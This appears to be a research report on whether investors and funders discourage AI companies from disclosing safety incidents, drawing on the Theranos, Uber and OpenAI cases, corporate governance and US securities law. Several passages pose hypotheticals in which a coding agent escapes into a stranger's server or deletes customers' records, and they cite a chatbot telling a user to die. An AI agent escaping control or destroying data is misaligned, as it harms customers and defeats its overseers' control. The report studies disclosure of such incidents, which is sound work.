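The family of at least one Theranos director, George Shultz, heard the complaints well before the public did, but Shultz initially sided with the company. The investors could have hired a laboratory expert or compared the device's results with a hospital's, but many did neither. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's $100 million investment, testified at Holmes's trial that the family's firm avoided checking too much because it feared losing its chance to invest. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

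Theranos's investors lost nearly everything they put in because they did not know the truth about the company, and nothing here suggests that they wanted Holmes to hide it. However, their eagerness to get into the deal made it easier for her to do so. Holmes's shares carried so many extra votes that investors could not have removed her, so Theranos does not fit the view that freeing managers from investors makes them more candid.

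### Uber: an investor who heard before the victims

In October 2016, hackers broke into Uber's systems and stole data on 57 million customers and drivers. Uber, then led by chief executive Travis Kalanick, found out the following month. The company decided not to tell the victims or the authorities, Firstpost reported, and paid the hackers $100,000 to destroy the data.

Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer, handled the response. Uber made the payment through a program that normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan had a strong reason for secrecy unrelated to investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had given it sworn testimony about ten days before the hackers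 made contact. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation.

The board eventually helped expose the breach when a law firm it had hired to examine Sullivan's security team found the hack. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick by then, knew of the breach for more than two months before Uber announced it on November 21, 2017. According to DIGIT, the company first wanted to establish the scale of the breach and dismiss two executives who had apparently tried to hide it.

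SoftBank learned of Uber's data breach while negotiating to invest as much as $10 billion in the company, mostly by buying shares from existing holders. Uber confirmed that it had told SoftBank before the public, and called this "consistent with our duty to disclose to a potential investor", according to techpartner.news' *Uber told SoftBank about data breach before telling public*. *The Wall Street Journal* said the conversation took place about three weeks before its own report, which would mean early November. Fortune (2017) reported that SoftBank and another firm agreed on November 12 to lead the investment.

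Uber waited about a year to notify both SoftBank and the victims, but it told SoftBank roughly three weeks earlier. A driver could have used those weeks to watch for fraud. Uber said that what it told SoftBank was preliminary, and that it informed regulators and customers once it understood more. A company can reasonably check its facts before alarming millions of people, but Uber was willing to share preliminary facts with an investor about to spend billions of dollars.

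SoftBank completed the deal in January 2018. It had planned from the start to buy existing shares at less than the official $69 billion valuation, so the discount does not measure the cost of the breach. There is no sign that SoftBank asked Uber to delay the announcement, or that the deal caused the original decision to hide the breach, which Uber made months before the two companies began to negotiate.

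The venture firm Benchmark, one of Uber's older investors, held about 13 percent of the shares and a seat on the board. In 2017 it sued Kalanick for concealing mismanagement. Pollman points out that the complaint treated Benchmark as a deceived investor, although its director had a duty to make sure that such information reached the board.

Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the US states over the breach. That was about 0.2 percent of a $69 billion valuation, far less than the 2.4 percent loss that would have cancelled the gain from waiting in the earlier dilution example.

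### OpenAI: investors who had no vote

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors could not appoint or remove its directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, but had no board seat. On November 17 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the board.

The directors gave no examples at the time, but several emerged later. In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, with Bing users in India. The two companies' joint safety board was supposed to review the model first but had not. By several accounts, OpenAI's directors learned of this from an employee, not Altman. The deployment in India was one of the red flags that led to the firing, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

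More evidence came from the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, an early donor. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said his claim was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Press accounts of the trial differ on whether this was the model that Microsoft used in India. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, but the case concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors.

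The test in India went ahead without a review, in breach of procedure, though nobody has reported that it harmed anyone. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, was running the test, so some of its staff presumably knew of it before OpenAI's directors did. The public learned of it only in 2024, when a former employee described it to reporters. A funder that takes part in a failure has its own reputation to protect, and may prefer silence even if the news would not affect its share price.

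Altman returned to OpenAI four days after the board fired him. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". The investors had no votes, but they had jobs and money that employees wanted. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Investors had also been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. Most of the directors who had removed Altman then left the board.

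It is impossible to say how much of this the investors caused, because many employees wanted Altman back for their own reasons. The dispute was also over who should run the company, and an outside review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Nobody has shown that investors knew what the directors were complaining about, let alone that they wanted to keep the test in India quiet. Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". That is a fair conclusion about the board's power, but its implications for disclosure are less clear.

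### Whether an insulated board would disclose more

Many people who worry about investor pressure want boards that investors cannot control. Such a board would disclose more incidents only if funders wanted silence and could otherwise impose it, and if the board itself preferred openness.

Funders do not always want silence. Theranos's investors would have been far better off with the truth, and SoftBank wanted to know about the breach before it paid. Funders seem more likely to want silence if they already own shares and hope to sell them soon, or if they took part in the failure, as Microsoft did in India. There is no public evidence in any of the three cases that a funder asked a company to hide or delay an announcement.

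Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made it hard for investors to impose decisions by voting. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of shareholders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it argued that this legal form is not enough by itself, because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The Trust has up to five members, who have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors, currently four of seven.

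Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 percent and generally cannot change the outcome of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public's votes. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

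The founders' wealth depends on the share price, although their voting power does not. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A 1 percent fall in the price would cost each of them about $200 million on paper, or $40 million counting only the 20 percent of their shares that they have not pledged to give away. This need not influence how they handle an incident, but they are unlikely to be indifferent to the price.

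The trustees have no such stake, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they also have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would influence the disclosure of an incident mainly through the directors they had chosen, and only if someone told those directors about it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' experience in global health, national security, central banking and physics supports the second point, but a trustee doesn't need to be an AI researcher to ask whether the company has had any incidents.

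OpenAI now has a different arrangement. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of a public benefit corporation that runs the business, and can appoint and remove all of that corporation's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains some unusually direct rules for decisions about safety:

- The corporation's board may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
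- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information.
- The corporation must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

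These rules seem well suited to resisting an investor who wants to release a dangerous model, but they do less to ensure that incidents are disclosed. A committee that halts a release need not explain its decision to outsiders, and an annual report on the mission could omit every incident without breaking the agreement. The quarterly meetings may be more useful, since the attorney general's staff can ask questions. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish incidents or to report each one to that office.

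Critics also doubt that the foundation is independent of the business. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, published by an advocacy group. Two bank executives joined both boards in July 2026, while OpenAI was considering a stock offering (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

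The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial interest. At the end of 2025, its stake and related rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, some forty times what it gave away in grants that year. Its directors could sincerely believe that a high valuation serves the charity. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, objects that the foundation could sell its whole stake and keep control of the board through a special class of shares. Selling might improve disclosure, because the foundation would no longer lose money when bad news came out.

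OpenAI's old board is the best evidence against the claim that investor pressure keeps AI companies quiet about safety incidents. Investors could not remove its members, and the nonprofit owed investors no duty to protect the share price. Yet the directors knew about the test in India for months without telling the public, and they did not mention it when they fired Altman. They may have feared a lawsuit or thought the matter was confidential.

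Insulation from investors could still help in a narrower case, where a manager wants to disclose an incident and investors threaten to replace the manager for doing so. The founders' votes at Anthropic and the foundation's powers at OpenAI would make that threat hard to carry out. But investors could refuse to provide more money, which is serious for companies with such large computing bills.

No study has compared how readily insulated and ordinary AI companies disclose incidents, and there are too few such companies for a good comparison. Amir, Levi and Livne found that listed companies that withheld news of cyberattacks had weaker governance. But such studies often count protection from shareholders as weak governance, so this finding hardly supports more insulation.

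### Donors and governments

Donors do not own shares, so they lose no money when the valuation falls. They may care more about a charity's reputation and their influence over it. A donor who can stop giving has much the same leverage as an investor who funds in stages. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million when it was a nonprofit, after pledging $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2017, when the founders discussed creating a for-profit business, Musk thought his ownership should reflect his position as the largest backer. This dispute was about control, and there is no good evidence that donors have affected how an AI developer disclosed an incident.

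Governments can be investors, customers and regulators at once. State investment funds now buy into private companies at a late stage, as the Abu Dhabi firm MGX did with OpenAI. Such a fund wants a return, but its government may also want access to the technology, which could make the investor more forgiving of failures. This is a guess because the terms of these investments are largely private.

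There is better evidence of governments using their power as customers. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards from its model, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that a federal court ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, and both sides conducted it in public, so it does not show a government using its contracts to keep a company quiet. It might make other suppliers wary of telling the Pentagon about a failure, but nobody has documented this.

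### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could reveal incidents that a company and its funders would rather keep quiet, but they often depend on the company. METR has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It also let Anthropic redact its October assessment. An evaluator that refused such terms would probably see much less, and one that published something very damaging might not be given access again. There is no documented case of METR softening a finding for this reason, and its openness about the redactions suggests a fair amount of independence.

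Company money has affected what at least one testing group told outsiders. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test models. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that its contract had kept it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. The contract restricted disclosure of a benchmark's funding, not of a safety incident, but a similar clause could keep an evaluator from reporting an incident.

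The strongest evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their work checked. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits, and the factories then polluted less.

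A central fund could pay AI evaluators in the same way. Access would be harder to arrange because evaluators looking for past incidents need the developer's own logs, whereas an auditor can sample the air from a chimney.

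## When securities law requires a company to disclose an incident

Under American securities law, a company can usually stay silent about a safety incident without committing fraud, even if the news would lower its share price. That changes if a specific rule requires the company to report the incident, if omitting it would make something the company has said misleading, or if the company is selling shares to the public.

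### Silence and half-truths

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 is the main American rule against securities fraud. It forbids making an untrue statement of material fact, or leaving one out when the omission makes a statement misleading. The rule covers the purchase or sale of any security, so a private company must obey it during a funding round, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues note in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025).

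The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that deals with statements. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil that typically contained about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41 percent. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation, Item 303, had required Macquarie to describe "known trends or uncertainties" likely to affect its revenue.

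The justices ruled unanimously that investors could sue over an omission under this part of Rule 10b-5 only if it made something Macquarie had said misleading. Breaking Item 303 was not enough. The Court illustrated the difference between silence and a half-truth with a child who eats a whole cake and either doesn't tell his parents or tells them he had dessert. By the same reasoning, a developer whose agent has broken into a stranger's server may be able to say nothing about it, but it can't tell investors that testing turned up a few minor bugs.

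After *Macquarie*, the SEC can still act against a company that omits information its regulations require. The Court declined to decide exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth, or whether silence can violate the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Company insiders who know important private news must generally disclose it or refrain from trading, and some courts apply the same duty to a company that trades in its own shares. *Macquarie* therefore may not protect a company that sells new shares while hiding a serious incident.

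An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove six things: a misleading statement or omission about a material fact; intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness; a connection to the purchase or sale of a security; reliance on the statement; a financial loss; and a causal link between the deception and the loss. Intent is often the hardest to prove. Before investors can demand internal documents, their complaint must describe specific facts that make deception at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Shareholders who suspect that a developer has concealed an AI agent's escape will struggle to find such facts without a leak.

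The requirement of intent also protects a company that does not know what its systems have done, which gives it another reason not to search hard for incidents, although deliberately avoiding the truth may count as recklessness. The rule can also discourage candor because it punishes misleading statements more readily than silence. A developer that publishes accounts of three incidents risks being accused of misleading investors by leaving out a fourth, and a private developer can reduce that risk by publishing nothing.

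### Selling shares to the public

Silence is riskier when a company registers shares for public sale. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact, or omits a material fact that the rules require or that is needed to keep the document from being misleading. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably. The banks therefore have good reason to ask about incidents before the sale.

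Buyers who complain only that a company left out a fact must still identify a rule that required the company to disclose it, and Form S-1 does not specifically require disclosure of AI incidents. The rules most likely to apply are Item 105, which covers the material risks of investing in the company, and Item 303. If an agent deleted records at several large customers and those customers delayed renewing their contracts, Item 303 would probably require the company to describe the threat to its revenue, and it could hardly do that without mentioning the cause. An incident in which an agent escapes but does nothing else fits less easily under either item.

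Section 11 has other limits. It applies to the registration statement as of the date it took effect, so an incident the following week does not count. It does not apply to private funding rounds, which have no registration statement. It also measures losses from no higher than the offering price, so someone who pays $110 on the first day for a share offered at $83 can claim only for a fall below $83.

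### Which incidents are material

The legal definition of "material" comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a shareholder vote on selling TSC's assets. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. The fact need not change anyone's vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

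That mix includes what a company has already disclosed. The document sent to TSC's shareholders did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. It did disclose National's stake and that National had nominated half the directors, so the Court would not declare the missing detail material without a trial. An AI company might similarly argue that news of one misbehaving agent adds little to a long published report on how its agents misbehave in tests. That argument would be weaker if the agent had harmed a real customer.

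In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same definition to Rule 10b-5. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, then accepted an offer, and shareholders who had sold earlier sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. A merger can end a small company's independent existence, so even early talks may be material. Similarly, an AI incident that threatened to close a company could be material before it was clear whether the company would close.

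The Court in *Basic* also held that a company's need for secrecy does not affect whether information is material. A developer may have good reasons to keep the details of an incident from rivals, but the incident can still matter to investors. Similarly, a false denial does not make a trivial fact material. In a footnote, the Court added that "no comment" generally counts as silence, so a company that wants to keep an incident private is safer saying "no comment" than falsely denying it.

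Few incidents are material to the largest developers on cost alone. The table shows a $100 million loss as a share of company value.

| Value of the company | A $100 million loss as a share of that value |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $60 billion | 0.17% |
| $1.25 trillion | 0.008% |
| $1.75 trillion | 0.006% |

For the largest company in the table, the loss comes to a little over half a cent on a $100 share. A loss would have to reach $17.5 billion to equal 1 percent of the company's value. Accountants often compare a loss with annual profit instead, sometimes using 5 percent as a rough threshold, but that comparison is little help when a company makes no profit. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on any such percentage alone.

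Weighing probability against magnitude can give a very different result. Suppose investors see a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the $1.75 trillion company a fifth of its value, or $350 billion. The expected loss is $3.5 billion. If they learn of a near miss that raises their estimate to 3 percent, the expected loss rises by $7 billion, 70 times the $100 million loss in the table. The increase is still only 0.4 percent of the company's value, and the Court did not say what percentage would be enough. These probabilities are invented, and in practice the company and its investors would probably disagree about the real ones.

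Some consequences of an incident are hard to express as a percentage. In its 2018 cybersecurity guidance, the SEC told companies to consider harm to their reputation and to their relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as possible lawsuits or government investigations. For an AI developer, it would also matter whether the same fault might affect its main product, whether it had to withdraw a model, and whether it had used safety as a selling point for that model. Investors have a reason to care about safety failures caused by carelessness if the company tells customers such as hospitals and banks that it takes unusual care.

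### Risks that have already happened

Companies publish risk factors in prospectuses and annual reports, and report material changes to them each quarter. These risk factors mostly describe what "could" or "may" go wrong. Shareholders have argued that this wording becomes a half-truth once the event it describes has happened, and two cases about personal data have largely supported that argument.

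In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug about three years old in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers collect profile information that users had marked as private. Google kept the relevant logs for just two weeks, so it could only estimate that the bug had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people. Facebook was then in the middle of a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on its users. Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the bug would draw regulators' attention. They wrote that disclosure "almost guarantees" that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, will testify before Congress.

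According to the shareholders' complaint, Pichai approved a plan to conceal the problem. In April and July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug and the memo in October.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that shareholders could sue over both quarterly reports. At that stage, the court had to assume that the complaint's factual claims were true. It reasoned that warning of a risk that "could" occur may mislead investors if the company knows that it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before filing the reports. The court responded that Alphabet's business depended on users' trust, and that a flaw that went unnoticed for three years pointed to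 wider security problems. The memo had also described other vulnerabilities.

Alphabet also argued that the bug had exposed no financial or medical information and harmed no user, and that its revenue had grown. The court still let the claim proceed. It cited the scale of the problem, the predictions in the memo, the market's reaction and Alphabet's own statements about the importance of trust as evidence of materiality. The shares fell by about $76 over the three days after the story appeared, but most of the fall came on the third day, when the whole market dropped sharply, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024, so no jury decided whether the shareholders were right.

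According to the complaint, managers deliberately delayed notification for more than six months, and investors were among those not told. The complaint does not suggest that funders caused the delay. Alphabet was very profitable and did not need to raise money, and the memo was about regulators and Congress.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business". Shareholders alleged that Facebook knew by then that Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data. A lower court dismissed this claim because newspapers had already reported the misuse. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the warnings were false. The judges thought the lower court's approach "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew", as The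 D&O Diary recounts in *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023). Earlier press coverage of an incident therefore may not protect a company that continues to describe it as only a possibility.

Facebook had a reasonable argument that "could" in its sentence described harm to the business, which might not yet have happened, and not the improper access. Courts elsewhere have sometimes accepted similar arguments. The Sixth Circuit decided in an unpublished 2015 opinion that a warning about future harm would not generally mislead investors about the present. Alphabet had claimed in its failed appeal to the Supreme Court that six circuits were split over whether risk factors must mention past events.

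The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which SEC lawyers also signed, supported the shareholders. After hearing argument, the Court dismissed the appeal without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's rulings therefore still apply in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

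*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* was still before the trial court in 2026. That year, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that shareholders could not revive a claim over a spokesperson's March 2017 statement that Facebook's investigation had not found anything suggesting wrongdoing. Earlier rulings had held that the shareholders failed to show that Facebook knew at the time that Cambridge Analytica was still using the data. Facebook did not try to dismiss another part of the case, which concerns its assurances that users controlled their information at a time when it was allegedly sharing that information with selected companies.

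### The four-day rule for cyber incidents

Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but the rule does not set a number of days. In the invented case of the deleted records, the safety team took 13 days to classify the event. If the company were listed and the incident fell under the rule, those 13 days would not count toward the four-day deadline, although the SEC might ask why the decision took so long.

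The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely material effect. It does not have to publish technical details that would hinder its response. The US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 solely because a company missed the deadline, so enforcement depends mostly on the SEC.

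Many AI incidents fall outside the rule, which covers unauthorized events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's own information systems or the information on them. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would qualify if it were material. An agent's deletion of customers' records from the company's servers would probably also qualify if material, because the rule does not require a human attacker. An incident in which a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself would not qualify, however serious the consequences, because it would involve no unauthorized access to the system.

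The best-known SEC case about cyber disclosure ended without resolving much. Hackers hid malicious code in network management software sold by SolarWinds, which exposed many of its customers, including government agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors before and after the attack.

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. He found that SolarWinds had adequately warned investors about the risk of attacks, and that its first Form 8-K about the hack was not misleading given how little the company knew at the time. He let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website, which described stronger passwords and access controls than SolarWinds allegedly had. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement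 Action* (2025) calls these "a narrow slice" of the original fraud claims.

The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed in principle to settle. Instead, on November 20, they jointly ended the case, and the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. McGuireWoods points out in *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) that the filing contains no explanation of what had changed. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it was using its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Security officers may feel safer, but shareholders can still cite the judge's ruling on the website statement.

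### The SEC's position on AI

The SEC has declined to adopt a disclosure rule specific to AI and relies on materiality instead, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Under this approach, harm to users or bystanders matters only if investors would consider it important, usually because it could hurt the company. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, argues that materiality should drive what companies disclose. Strauss and colleagues accept that principle but want the SEC to add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K.

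The SEC has mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that a review of court filings since 2000 found 23 AI-related SEC actions in federal court. Only three involved public companies, all small, and most of the others concerned promotional schemes or stock offerings that never happened. The SEC also settles some cases outside the courts, as it did in January 2025 after finding that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors about how often its AI system for taking drive-through orders needed human help.

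Private lawsuits over statements about AI are more common. Strauss and colleagues cite counts of 7 securities class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. If these suits concern inflated claims about a product, they are a poor guide to how a court would treat a hidden safety incident. The data-breach cases are closer because they involve a technical failure that the company knew about and investors did not.

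### Four hard cases

If a listed company's coding agent escaped into a stranger's server and did no damage, as in the earlier example, Item 1.05 probably would not apply, because the agent endangered someone else's system. (If the server's owner is also listed, it may have to consider filing its own report.) The developer could reasonably conclude that a single harmless escape is immaterial, so companies will often be able to keep near misses secret lawfully. A claim of immateriality would be harder to defend if the cause were a flaw in every agent the developer sells, or if its engineers had warned managers that the next escape could be disastrous. In *Alphabet*, the Ninth Circuit treated this kind of internal warning as evidence of materiality.

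Silence during a private funding round is harder to judge. In the earlier dilution example, investors would very probably have considered the hidden 5 percent loss important. If the managers said nothing relevant, *Macquarie* would help them, although some courts impose a duty to disclose on companies that sell their own shares. But founders raising $10 billion usually talk about their product. A slide saying that customers run the company's agents safely, or an incomplete answer to a direct question, could be a half-truth. Investors also usually obtain written assurances in the purchase contract. If one of these is false, they may be able to claim compensation without proving intent to deceive.

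Investors who buy shares privately are also at a disadvantage because they usually have to show that they relied on a particular statement. When someone buys on an exchange, courts normally presume, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Basic*, that the market price reflected the company's misleading public statements. This difference favors private investors who ask specific questions about incidents and keep the answers.

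A risk factor that still describes an incident as something that "could" happen after it has happened is the easiest of these cases to fix. If a company's AI agents have deleted customers' data, the company can write that this has happened and may happen again. The Ninth Circuit accepted similar wording in a case against Tesla, which had acknowledged that it was already having the kind of production problems it warned about. A company that keeps the old wording takes a real legal risk in California if the incident was material and its managers knew about it.

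Risk warnings need more careful wording when only part of the risk has come true. A company might warn that an agent "could escape our controls and cause serious harm" after an agent has escaped and caused none. The company could argue that the event it warned about has not happened. Shareholders would answer that the sentence makes the escape itself sound hypothetical, and *Facebook* supports that argument. Disclosing the escape would remove the problem with little legal risk, but it would also make the incident public.

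A developer might promise on its website to have outside experts test every major model before release, then skip the test once to meet a deadline and tell nobody. If the managers meant the promise when they made it, breaking it does not make the original statement fraudulent. Courts also tend to excuse vague aspirations, reasoning that investors know how to discount them. In *Alphabet*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims over ten other statements about matters such as privacy and security.

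Courts are stricter about concrete descriptions of the past and present. "We are committed to careful testing" is probably safe, but "outside experts test every major model before release" is false if the company repeats it after skipping a test. Courts disagree about whether a company must correct a statement that was true when made, so leaving an old promise on a web page carries some risk, but less than repeating it. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that a page written for customers can also mislead investors. Shareholders would still have to show that the skipped test was material, which would be difficult if the model had worked well.

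Companies can reduce this risk by promising less. A developer whose lawyers worry about a broken commitment may replace "we will" with "we aim to", leaving outsiders no firm promise to judge it by.

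## What public shareholders learn about AI incidents, and what they ask for

Listed American companies tell shareholders much more about the risks of AI than they did a few years ago. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 annual reports and finds that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count of the large companies in the S&P 500, in which the share that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

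Most of these warnings are brief and general. In 2024 companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences about AI risk, most often about legal trouble and competition. The National Law Review reports that the most common AI warning in the S&P 500 is about reputation, which 38 percent of companies mention. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* finds that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning biased AI rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

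Investors may be one reason for the increase. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) compares European and American companies and attributes the American warnings more to market pressure than to detailed regulation. Boards expect investors, among others, to look harder at AI. But companies that write more about AI risks don't necessarily tell shareholders about incidents that have already happened. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* argues that the usual wording reveals little about how often AI systems fail or how badly. Two studies published in the fall of 2026 examined this by searching companies' filings for traces of known incidents.

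### Whether companies had warned of the risk

Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned about the kinds of incidents they later had. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provided or used the AI systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. For each incident, they checked whether the company's risk factors covered that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next filing did. They could do this only for the 1,901 incidents that involved a company with suitable filings both before and after the incident.

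| | The company had already warned of this type of risk | The company had not warned of it |
|---|---|---|
| It disclosed the risk in its next filing, or reported the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| It did neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after. The other half includes many incidents that the company never mentioned, because the researchers counted a general warning about the type of harm as disclosure. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and the risk counted as disclosed because Alphabet had warned about that type of harm. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet gave no matching warning before or after. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents,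 or 1.7 percent.

In their risk disclosures, companies covered 67 percent of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, malfunctions or comes under attack, but only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. The researchers argue that this is because companies warn about harms that can cost them money. For example, the family of someone who dies in a crash can sue the carmaker, but a voter who reads false news written by a chatbot usually cannot sue anyone.

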